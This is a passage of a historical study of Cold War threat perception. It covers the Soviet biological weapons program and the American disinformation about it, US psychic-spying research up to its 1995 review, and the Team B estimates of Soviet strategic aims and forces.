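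Soviet officials thought the United States had closed its military biological weapons laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Visits to military sites could not disprove this, just as photographs of open country could not disprove the American Air Force's claims that Soviet missiles were hidden in barns and monasteries. Soviet officials may have found the idea easy to believe because the Soviet Union was itself hiding weapons research inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation.

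Leitenberg concludes that Soviet intelligence could not identify a single place where a hidden American program might have been operating at any time between 1971 and 1992. Zilinskas is sure that the most senior people in the KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service, knew the Americans had stopped, but he cites no document for this. A reason to doubt it is that, for part of the period when the Soviet leadership was deciding what to do, American agencies were deliberately feeding Soviet intelligence evidence that the program continued.

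### The American deception

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead the Soviet Union about American research on chemical and biological weapons. One channel was a sergeant named Cassidy. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, the FBI arranged for him to meet a Soviet naval attaché in 1959, and he then worked as a double agent for two decades. Another channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans.

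For about eighteen months after Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, the FBI and the army sent Moscow false messages claiming that the country was continuing an offensive biological program in secret. They had not told the rest of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

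Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, asked in his article *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. He later told a conference at Princeton that the disinformation operation "may have spurred the Soviets" to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents. The timing is consistent with his view, since the false reports arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971 and the Central Committee approved the program's expansion a few months later. The reports also came through channels that Soviet intelligence trusted, and they confirmed what many Soviet officials already suspected.

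Leitenberg looked for evidence that the reports had influenced the decision and found none. The Central Committee papers he had from 1986 to 1992 never mention them. He had also interviewed foreign ministry officials, senior scientists in the program and former staff of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He concluded that the deception, which he calls "incomprehensibly foolish", did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

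The papers are weaker evidence than the interviews. The earliest dates from about fifteen years after the decision, and officials working out how to conceal a weapons program in 1990 had little reason to mention spy reports from 1970. They would probably have left them out even if the reports had influenced the decision. Someone on the Politburo's staff, by contrast, might have heard why the program grew. But very few people knew the reasons in 1971, and Leitenberg may not have interviewed any of them.

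The 2012 history is a little more cautious than Leitenberg's testimony. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes it as calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" and adds that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. The two positions are compatible, because false reports can make people more confident in a suspicion without changing what they do about it.

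The journalist Edward Jay Epstein claimed that it was the Soviets who deceived the Americans. In *Disinformation* (1982), he wrote that two of the FBI's Soviet sources, one of them Polyakov (code-named Tophat), reported in 1969 that Soviet leaders were shocked by an American lead in chemical and biological weapons and were about to start a crash program to catch up. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, passed this on to Nixon. After Nixon's announcement, the same sources reported that the Soviets had dropped the idea. Epstein believed that the KGB controlled both men and had used them to lull the Americans.

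Epstein was probably wrong about Polyakov. Blakemore, in a History.com article, describes Polyakov as the Americans' most trusted source on the Soviet military for nearly 25 years. The Soviet Union executed him in 1988, six years after Epstein wrote. If his 1969 reports were honest, some Soviet leaders feared an American lead before Nixon renounced biological weapons. That would be useful evidence that fear drove the Soviet program, but the evidence comes from a single journalist's account of what the FBI told the president.

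### The biologists' case for a weapon

Zilinskas thinks the push for the new program came from scientists who wanted to do genetics. Soviet biology was in a poor state. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the modern theory of heredity, and until 1964 the state banned the teaching of any theory but his. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

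Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with many contacts in the West, could see how far behind Soviet biologists were. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Zilinskas argues that Ovchinnikov saw stressing biology's military uses as the only quick way to get money for it, and that he could do this by warning that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons.

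In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memo saying that the new biology was vital to national defence, modelled on a physicist's memo urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who had not read the memo but had heard about it from friends in the academy. Ovchinnikov is also said, perhaps wrongly, to have complained that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists interviewed for the 2012 history said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the influence and the funding.

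He needed an ally in the military, since Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had directed the biological weapons program since 1954. Smirnov was in some trouble because a faction in the ministry thought that his program had achieved little and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need it.

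Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons may have made Smirnov's position worse. The United States gave them up partly because it judged that they had little military use, and Smirnov's critics could say the same about Soviet weapons. But if the Americans had only pretended to stop, their decision was a reason to expand the Soviet program. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov told his colleagues this. That is a plausible reconstruction, but there is no record of what Smirnov said. Like Arthur Compton in 1942, he stood to gain if the government accepted his assessment of the enemy.

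He could also point to American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a doctor's article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such a piece without official approval of the idea. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers made the same assumption about the American journal and took one man's speculation for US policy. This mirror-imaging made an open society look more threatening than a closed one would have.

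Some of the reasons for the program had little to do with American biological weapons. The Soviet military tended to copy any new Western technology, whatever it was for. It also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, and one senior general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the weapons were meant for use against China. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military had no means of using them against the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

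Brezhnev may also have had a political reason. He was improving relations with the United States despite opposition in his own party. According to one account, he assured the Politburo in 1971 that massive military programs would still continue, and a secret new one would have helped show that he meant it.

### Whether the belief caused the program

A false belief about a rival can cause a government to start a program, or help officials justify one they want for other reasons. The KGB briefings are good evidence that the belief in a hidden American program helped officials justify the Soviet one. The briefings reconciled scientists to work that many would otherwise have found hard to defend, especially after their country signed a treaty against it. But they took place after the decision, so they are poor evidence of what caused it.

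Several facts suggest that fear of the Americans was not the main cause. The Soviet program was over forty years old by 1971. Leitenberg points out that when it began, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy, and no other country had a biological weapons program. Soviet weapons could have deterred the Americans from using theirs only if the Americans knew about them, but the Soviet Union went to great lengths to hide them. The program also kept growing during years when Soviet intelligence searched unsuccessfully for an American counterpart.

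Still, the belief that the Americans were ahead may have been necessary, even if the men who promoted it did not share it. Even if Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories, Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and neither cared much what the Americans were doing, they had to persuade generals who doubted that biological weapons were worth having. If Zilinskas is right, they did this by telling the generals that the Americans were ahead. That argument would have failed if the generals had trusted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. On this account, the threat inflation was at least partly deliberate, and it worked because the people who approved the money were genuinely afraid.

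The American deception could also have done its damage here, if a GRU officer told a doubtful general that good sources confirmed what Smirnov was saying. That would have been enough, even if the deception gave nobody the idea of expanding the program. Leitenberg's evidence does not rule this out, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened.

The program would probably have continued in some form whatever the Soviet Union believed, because it already had its own institutes and a general to defend it. The belief that the Americans were cheating probably helped to make it as large as it was, but historians can only guess how much while the files remain closed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 900-page study that they could not settle why the Soviet Union had wanted these weapons.

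### Gorbachev and the cover-up

Western governments had suspected a Soviet program at least since 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and described Biopreparat from the inside.

According to internal Soviet documents summarised in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the foreign ministry cautiously proposed in January 1990 to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the proposal the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

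According to Hoffman's summary, Yazov objected because of earlier Soviet denials, not because of any danger from American weapons. By 1990 those denials had become a reason to keep hiding the program, which is one of several ways a weapons program can outlast its purpose.

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a history of the program that left a good deal out. Hoffman thinks it is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before then. Leitenberg has no doubt that Gorbachev knew the program existed and was illegal, because the leadership had been discussing it under the name "Special Problems" since November 1986. Those discussions produced a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program.

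Western leaders and diplomats raised the program with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Shevardnadze's notes for a meeting with the American secretary of state in August 1990 include "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, he mentioned an unpleasant story that he did not want to tell, and wrote of it that lying is always unproductive. Gorbachev was in a very weak position in these months because he was losing Eastern Europe and relied on hard-liners at home, and the officers in charge of the program routinely lied to him about it.

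The two sides agreed to visit each other's laboratories. British and American experts toured Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In December, a Soviet team that included Alibek came to the United States and saw Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American program. Alibek has said the trip convinced him that there was no American program, and he defected within a year. His superiors had access to the same findings but did not shut anything down.

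### Yeltsin and the failed inspections

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March of that year. He banned it by decree and promised to dismiss the officers responsible, but they kept their jobs. Russia declared to the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree, but the American and British governments did not believe this. The Spectator (1993) obtained a private letter of 24 August 1992 in which the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state told their Russian counterpart that they were "very concerned" that parts of the program were still running.

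Under this pressure, Russia signed the Trilateral Statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, which promised access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators argued over the terms from 1993 until the talks collapsed in 1996. President Clinton appealed to Yeltsin several times, but Yeltsin had lost interest.

The United States and the European Union paid to convert the program's civilian sites, run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, to ordinary research and business, which let outsiders see what the sites were doing. The three main defence ministry laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. When Zilinskas wrote in 2016, they were as secret as in Soviet times, and Russia had gone back to denying that an offensive program had ever existed.

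In February 2012 Vladimir Putin, about to return to the presidency, listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the future, and his defence minister promised to work on the new types. Some Russian commentators defended the plan by claiming the United States was already building such weapons. Russian officials have made similar accusations since 1995, and made many more after the Covid-19 outbreak.

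The United States has also become more suspicious of Russia. For years the State Department only questioned, in its annual arms control reports, whether Russia was complying with the convention. By 2022 it stated that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program. It has published little of its evidence in those reports, and outsiders cannot check either the American finding or the Russian denial without access to the three laboratories.

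## American research on psychic spying, 1972–1995

Between 1972 and 1995, the CIA, the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) spent about $17 million on parapsychology research. Parapsychology is the study of supposed mental powers that the known senses and forces cannot explain, such as telepathy (reading and sending thoughts) and psychokinesis (moving objects by thought). Most scientists are not convinced that any of these powers is real. The agencies began the research largely because they believed the Soviet Union was doing the same work, and they worried about a Soviet lead. The Soviet work had reportedly grown because of a story about the Americans.

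### The Nautilus story

In 1960 French journalists reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy between the shore and the deeply submerged nuclear submarine Nautilus. The Navy denied it. But that April Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist at Leningrad University, told a group of leading Soviet scientists that the Americans were now testing telepathy on submarines. He said that Soviet researchers had run successful telepathy tests under Stalin and that it was "urgent that we throw off our prejudices". He got state money for a telepathy laboratory.

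This account comes from *Controlled Offensive Behavior*, a secret study that LaMothe (1972), an Army captain, wrote for the DIA. LaMothe believed that the French story had stimulated Soviet research, but his only evidence is the speech and its timing. He wrote only that Soviet leaders "apparently" took Vasiliev's advice. Vasiliev had been able to publish a book on mysterious mental phenomena in 1959, so official attitudes were softening before the story appeared. He also wanted the laboratory, much as Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics when he later warned about the Pentagon. The Nautilus story gave Vasiliev a good argument for the laboratory, but it may not have decided the outcome.

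### How the rumour came back

In 1970 the Western writers Sheila Ostrander and Lynn Schroeder published a bestseller, *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, which claimed that the Soviet military and secret police backed Soviet psychic research. Weinberger writes in *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room* that the idea of Soviet spending soon became a "self-reinforcing justification" for American spending.

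LaMothe relied heavily on this book, which was the basis for his closing section on the military uses of psychic powers. Elsewhere he cited an astrologer's warning that the Soviets would soon steal secrets with "out-of-the-body spies". His study also covered less exotic threats from drugs, hypnosis, light and sound. He warned that the Soviets' research on parapsychology might sooner or later let them read secret American documents, shape the thoughts of American leaders, disable equipment and kill officials, all at a distance. He conceded that this sounded like science fiction.

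LaMothe gave inconsistent figures for Soviet spending. The body of his study included estimates for 1967 of $13 million and about $20 million, and a report of $21 million. His summary gave only the $21 million, as though it were the current budget. From that figure and the Soviet "head start", he suggested that Soviet knowledge was superior to American.

LaMothe also had to address a 1964 review of the Soviet literature by analysts at the Library of Congress, which concluded that official support was unlikely and that the research might soon end. He wrote that events in 1959 and 1960 had apparently proved the analysts wrong, but those events came before their review, so they could have taken them into account.

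In June 1972, Harold Puthoff, a laser physicist at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, tested a New York artist named Ingo Swann and circulated a report. Puthoff (1996), in *CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute*, recalls that two CIA visitors arrived a few weeks later and told him of growing concern about how much the Soviet security services were spending on parapsychology. Most Western scientists thought the field was nonsense, so the CIA wanted a laboratory outside the universities for a quiet, classified investigation. The visitors hid objects in a box for Swann to describe, liked the results, and arranged an eight-month pilot study for $49,909.

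LaMothe's study is dated July 1972, so it can hardly have started the CIA's interest. More probably, both agencies were reacting to the same reports.

#### The agency that said no

The CIA also tried to interest the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded unusual research for the Pentagon. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the CIA office paying for the work, told ARPA's director about a supposed Soviet method of signalling to submarines. Experimenters would kill a baby rabbit on shore, and its mother, aboard the submarine, would become agitated. The crew would take her agitation as a signal to surface for orders.

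ARPA sent George Lawrence, a psychologist, to SRI in December 1972. He took along Ray Hyman, a psychologist and amateur magician. Puthoff and his colleague Russell Targ were then testing Uri Geller, an Israeli entertainer who said he could bend spoons with his mind. Geller covered his eyes and named a number that Lawrence had written down, but Hyman could see him peeking. When Geller moved a compass needle by 5 degrees, Lawrence stamped his foot and moved it by 45. Lawrence later told CIA officials, "Every damn dime of this is nonsense", and ARPA never funded any psychic research.

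Lawrence had seen an informal demonstration because Puthoff and Targ would not let him watch their controlled experiments. His visit could show that Geller used tricks, but not that every result at SRI was worthless. Still, both agencies had heard the same stories about the Soviets, and after looking at the American evidence, ARPA decided not to fund the research.

### What a remote viewer did

Most of the American research concerned remote viewing, the claimed ability to describe a place one has not visited and cannot see. In the early experiments one person, the "beacon", drove to a site near the laboratory while the viewer stayed behind and tried to draw and describe it. A judge who did not know which description belonged to which site then tried to match them. These tests were flawed because a viewer might guess something from how long the drive took, and a judge who had already matched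 one site could rule it out for the next description.

Later experiments mostly used photographs from *National Geographic*. Jessica Utts, a statistician who reviewed the program in 1995, explains the scoring in a chapter of *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995). The experimenter picked a target photograph at random from a set of five. The viewer described it without seeing it, sometimes with questions from a monitor who had not seen it either. A judge then ranked all five photographs by how well they matched the description, from 1 for the best match to 5 for the worst. The score was the rank of the true target.

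By luck alone the average rank would be 3. The researchers measured success by an effect size:

effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2

The √2 is the standard deviation of a rank equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. A viewer who scored at chance would have an effect size of 0, and a perfect viewer about 1.4.

Suppose the true target's average rank is 2.5 over a viewer's 40 sessions, for an effect size of about 0.35. Luck would produce a result that good about once in 80 such series, so most researchers would call it statistically significant. But a viewer could get this average with the true target in first place in only 30 percent of sessions, compared with 20 percent by luck alone. An intelligence officer with one description of a Soviet building, and no set of five photographs to compare it with, would learn very little from such a viewer.

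For spying, the researchers gave the viewer a map reference instead of sending a beacon. In July 1974 the CIA asked for a description of a research centre at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia. The viewer, Pat Price, drew a large crane similar to one at the site, and over two weeks he produced several hours of tape and a notebook of drawings. Puthoff considers this a striking success, but admits that the material also contained errors. His assessment is hard to judge without counting everything Price got wrong, and the CIA kept its evaluation in a separate report. According to Puthoff, one group of analysts refused to look at the material because it was unscientific, and another because it might be demonic.

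### What the agencies knew of the Soviet work

The CIA's *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977) opens by stating that analysts had studied several decades of Soviet publications and found "no clear indication of the quality, extent, or intent" of any research with practical uses. They also found no clear signs that the Soviet military or intelligence services were involved.

The CIA hired contractors to interview recent Soviet émigrés and reassess the published research. The agency concluded that the Soviet Union had a secret program, funded largely by the defence ministry and possibly by the KGB, with about ten research units. One Moscow institute supposedly employed several hundred people. But the CIA acknowledged that much of the information about these units dated from the mid to late 1960s and was second or third hand.

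One émigré reported that a secret Moscow laboratory was studying black magic and evaluating sorcerers, witches and their incantations. He heard this while waiting to emigrate, and had earlier heard that people who learned about the secret program received false information before leaving it. The CIA noted that his story might be disinformation but kept the laboratory on its list. It judged the Soviets "highly unlikely" to develop a working system of black magic.

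The analysts also explained away evidence against the program. Around 1968 the Soviet press began exposing psychic frauds and dismissing the subject, and some reports suggested that this was camouflage for secret work. The analysts called the poor quality of published Soviet research "an effective cover" for the better research they presumed to exist. The absence of secret results from the journals fitted the same theory. This reasoning leaves an observer almost no way to discover that a rival is doing little.

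Soviet scientists certainly did some research. Vasiliev had a laboratory, though with only about ten people, and others published on telepathy. It remains doubtful whether there was a large military program, and whether it had achieved anything.

The CIA often filled this gap with American results. It thought the Soviets could probably get some useful intelligence from remote viewing, because American experiments suggested that it worked. Where the Americans had done too little research to judge, as with influencing people by telepathy, the CIA supposed that the Soviets probably had enough data to know. An Army intelligence report quoted in Best's *CIA feared a widening "psychic gap" with the Soviets* contains a blunter version of the first inference: since the Americans had spied successfully by psychic means, the Soviets probably had too. This mirror-imaging made every apparent American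 success a reason to fear the Soviets more.

CIA analysts suspected that the Soviets were making the same mistake and believed in a large secret American program. At a 1973 conference in Prague, each Soviet delegate had separately asked an American psychic the same questions about remote viewing. The analysts thought that the Soviets had run into difficulties and wanted details of the American work. The Americans had published most of their applied results, but the Soviets would probably assume that these were the least interesting part. The United States did have a secret program by then, but it was very small.

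### Paying for a threat assessment

Puthoff writes that officials often described the purpose of the SRI work as "threat assessment", especially in the early years. The aim was more to learn what an enemy might do to the United States with psychic powers than to acquire such powers. In one study, his team simulated a field of twenty silos among which the Air Force would secretly move its missiles. They argued that an enemy with remote viewers could in principle find the missiles by combining many weak guesses.

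This purpose made the work easier to defend, because an official could support it without believing in psychic powers, as long as he thought the Soviets might have found something. But assessing whether the Soviets could use remote viewers required American ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Senate Armed Services Committee Congressionally Directed Action*, a declassified history of the program and its budget, states that the agency limited itself to assessing threats and collecting intelligence. As part of that work, it paid SRI to train viewers and assign them Soviet sites as targets. Drummond (2025), in *Mind Blown*, finds the same pattern in other Cold War research, where American agencies built programs like the ones they believed the Soviets had.

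The table combines Puthoff's figures for the CIA with those in the DIA's history.

| Period | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | CIA | about $200,000 |
| 1977–81 | Army commands | about $1.6 million |
| 1980–84 | DIA | about $2.9 million |
| 1986–89 | Army Surgeon General | about $6.4 million |
| 1991–92 | Added by Congress | $4 million |
| 1993–95 | DIA | $1.6 million |

The table's total leaves out Navy and Air Force projects, any later CIA spending and the pay for about ten staff posts. It is still small, less than the Soviet budget that LaMothe reported for a single year.

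The CIA dropped out in the mid-1970s, when Congress was investigating its other activities. The Army set up its own unit of viewers, and the program had several code names, including Grill Flame and Sun Streak, before the DIA renamed it Star Gate in January 1991.

The best argument for the program is that its low cost made it worthwhile as insurance against even a remote chance of Soviet success. But the same argument would justify research on black magic, or on anything else with a large enough imagined payoff. The argument works only if the research can produce a result that would end the program. In 1986, fourteen years after the first CIA contract, the Army Surgeon General's program still listed among its aims documenting that psychic phenomena "are real and reproducible". A National Research Council panel reported in 1988 that it had found little or no support for remote viewing, but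 funding continued in 1989.

The Soviet threat became less important to the program after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By the 1990s the DIA was looking for customers among military commands and task forces, and the viewers' assignments included drug interdiction and searches for missing people.

### The 1995 review

In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to consider taking over Star Gate. The CIA first hired the American Institutes for Research, a private non-profit organisation, to decide whether the research was sound and whether the intelligence was useful.

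To assess the research, the institutes chose one reviewer from each side of the dispute. Utts had written favourably about the evidence for psychic powers, and Hyman was a sceptic who had watched Geller peek in 1972. They examined about 80 publications, wrote separate reviews and then exchanged them. Two scientists from the institutes, neither with a background in parapsychology, joined the panel to weigh the points still in dispute.

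The reviewers agreed that viewers had scored hits more often than luck would explain, but disagreed about what this meant. Utts concluded that psychic functioning was "well established" by the standards of any other science. She argued that flaws or fraud could not easily explain why laboratories around the world had found effects of similar size. She saw little benefit in more experiments to prove that the ability existed and wanted research on how it worked. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, accepted that the results were probably not due to luck but denied that they demonstrated psychic powers.

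The other panel members leaned towards Hyman's view. The experiments had kept using the same viewers, the same judge and the same photographs, so nobody could separate a viewer's ability from some peculiarity of the judge or the pictures. Their conclusion seems right. Scoring better than chance shows that something besides chance affected the score, and either a small leak of information or a psychic power could do that. Utts fairly cited results from other laboratories in reply, but the panel wanted to know what had caused the hits, and the experiments could not establish that.

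For the second half of the review, which did not depend on this dispute, the institutes interviewed the program manager, three viewers and seven representatives of agencies that had used the viewers' reports. They also examined ratings that users had given the reports in 1994. Users said that the viewers sometimes got the general background right but did not supply the concrete details the agencies needed. The reports were inconsistent and required a lot of interpretation. Mumford and colleagues concluded that no agency had ever used the information to guide an operation.

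Puthoff objects that the review covered only a small part of the program. He has a point about "ever", since the interviewers spoke only to people involved at the end. He also cites President Carter's recollection that a psychic gave coordinates for an aircraft lost in Zaire, and that satellite cameras then found it there. One success is hard to weigh without knowing how many other coordinates psychics gave. Supporters could also complain that Hyman had served on the 1988 panel, and that David Goslin, the president of the institutes, had overseen it.

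The CIA had not asked the institutes to examine Star Gate's third component, the assessment of foreign research, so the review did not test the belief about the Soviets that had helped start the work. Star Gate's viewing operations had already stopped in the spring of 1995. Mumford and colleagues advised against continuing them in a report dated 29 September, and the program ended that year.

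## Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

An official who exaggerates a threat may believe the exaggeration or may be stretching the evidence to win support for a policy. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, because the estimate looks the same either way. Two American episodes, in 1950 and 1976, left better evidence than most of the participants' intentions. Paul Nitze, who worked on nuclear strategy in and around the government for about four decades, took part in both.

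### NSC 68 and the first Committee

Nitze ran the State Department's planning staff in 1950 and was the main author of NSC 68, a strategy review for the National Security Council that Truman had ordered on the day of his hydrogen bomb decision. NSC 68 warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack so heavy that the United States needed much larger air, ground and sea forces. It combined this forecast of capability with an account of a Soviet design to dominate the world.

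An introduction to Nitze's paper, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), quotes Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, as wanting to use it to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government into responding. In his 1969 memoirs, Acheson also defended how he had explained the Soviet threat to the public. He thought a public official could not argue like the writer of a doctoral thesis, and that if he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth", most other educators did the same.

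Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American military spending then more than tripled in three years. In December 1950 a group of private citizens formed the Committee on the Present Danger to campaign for rearmament, universal military service and American troops in Europe. Its founders included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, its chairman, who had signed the statement that the Super "should never be produced". Neither man supported every new weapon. The Committee disbanded in 1953.

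### The charge that estimates ran too low

By the 1970s some strategists believed that American intelligence underestimated Soviet forces. In two 1974 articles, Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND strategist, attacked the common view that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then overbuilt in response. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries had published since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found the forecasts had usually been too low.

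According to Garthoff, the secret estimates support him on missiles. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. Even the Air Force's dissenting estimate of 600 to 900 was too low. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles for a satisfactory deterrent, which a few hundred protected ones would provide. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and was building more than 1,000. Mirror-imaging would have improved this forecast.

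Wohlstetter's comparison covered only part of the record. He started in 1962, which left out the missile gap, and looked only at offensive weapons. In the late 1960s the agencies forecast up to 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. The Soviet Union deployed one such system, around Moscow, and a treaty later limited it to 100 launchers. The low ICBM forecasts were a good reason to re-examine the analysts' assumptions, but they gave little reason to expect that the next error would also be on the low side.

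### How outsiders came to rewrite the estimate

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens, took up the complaint. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that in August 1975 the board's chairman proposed to President Ford that outsiders produce a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA director, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate then in progress. Three members, including Edward Teller, examined it and found it weak. The board repeated its request in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

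Three panels, together called Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts. Two assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, on Soviet objectives, became so much better known that "Team B" usually means this panel alone. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. His associates were the academic William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official, were among the panel's five advisers.

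Pipes and his colleagues wrote in their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task resembled a lawyer's brief, since they had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates allowed. They had at most twelve weeks to do it.

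The Senate committee concluded that the panel's composition had predetermined the outcome. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

### From doctrine to intention

Pipes's panel began with a fair complaint about how analysts judged Soviet intentions. American estimates depended on photographs and intercepted signals, which are good evidence of what weapons a country has but poor evidence of why it has them. Analysts therefore had to assume a purpose, and the panel thought they had assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did, as mutual suicide.

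The panel tried to replace this assumption with evidence from Russian history and Soviet military writing. Soviet doctrine treated nuclear weapons as one means of coercion among many, and Soviet officers wrote about how to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel argued that doctrine was a guide to intention, because officials treated their rulers' statements as instructions, and so Communist rulers could not tell them things very different from what they meant. It concluded that Soviet leaders probably intended to win a nuclear war, since new missiles, hardened command posts and civil defence shelters all seemed to fit that intention.

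This reasoning left almost no room for contrary evidence. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that a nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel took it as an attempt to influence foreign opinion. When Soviet leaders backed down in a crisis, the panel attributed this to temporary military weakness rather than prudence.

The panel also asserted that American actions had little influence on Soviet long-term planning, though it had largely left American forces out of its study. Garthoff notes that the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile five years before the Soviet Union did, and that as late as 1980, after years of Soviet growth, it had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

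### The Backfire forecast

The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, could attack the United States. A recent CIA study of twelve flights estimated its radius at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, which suited targets in Europe and China. Most other agencies thought it could fly considerably farther.

Pipes and his colleagues argued that the dispute over the Backfire's range hardly mattered, because the Soviets could refuel the aircraft in flight. The United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 this way, and that aircraft's unrefuelled range was shorter than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. The argument was sound as a point about capability, but odd coming from a panel that had called mirror-imaging the gravest flaw in the estimates.

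The panel then listed the evidence that the Soviets did not intend to use the Backfire this way. They had no large tanker fleet, rarely practised refuelling, flew fairly short missions and did not use the Arctic bases that such attacks would need. The panel weighed this against signs of a new tanker and its own forecast that "perhaps 500 aircraft" would be off the production line by early 1984. It thought that so many Backfires, together with a smaller new bomber called the Fencer, would "appear excessive" for Europe and China alone, and so it treated its forecast of bombers not yet built as evidence of Soviet intentions.

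The Soviet Union had about 20 Backfires in late 1976 and 235 in 1984, an increase of roughly 30 a year. The panel's forecast required nearly 70 a year. During the SALT II arms control talks in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev promised to keep production at 30 a year, so diplomacy may have held the number down a little. The panel had relied partly on photographs of a factory being enlarged, much as Air Force analysts had relied on the floor space of the Fili plant twenty years earlier.

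### The missing submarine detector

American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force least vulnerable to Soviet attack, because the Soviets could not find them. Navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. The Soviet Union was also studying other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or its wake. The official estimate of 1975 gave these efforts little chance of success within ten years.

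Pipes's panel cited a good deal of evidence of such research, going back to the mid-1960s, but found no sign of a working system in service. Given how much the Soviets had spent, the panel wrote, the absence of one was "difficult to understand" and could imply that they had already deployed some systems that the Americans had not recognised. Critics often claim, not quite accurately, that the panel had no evidence of the research itself and treated that as suspicious.

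The simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. As with Vannevar Bush's search for a German bomb plant in 1942, finding nothing should have made a secret system at least slightly less likely, but the panel reasoned that it made one more likely.

The panel's more modest point, that the chance of a Soviet breakthrough was not zero, was reasonable, since ten years is a long time in research. The panel asked for a full review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", which would have been a sensible way to settle the matter. According to Garthoff, the threat never arose.

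### What the accuracy panel got wrong

Defenders of Team B have often cited its technical panels. The Senate committee found these the most rewarding of the three exercises, with real give and take between the two sides. The results on missile accuracy look worse now that historians have Soviet figures.

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked American estimates of this figure against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet arms industry. In the mid-1970s, US intelligence agencies put the error of the newest Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. After Team B challenged this, they generally assumed about 400 metres, which was further from the true figure of 650 to 700 metres.

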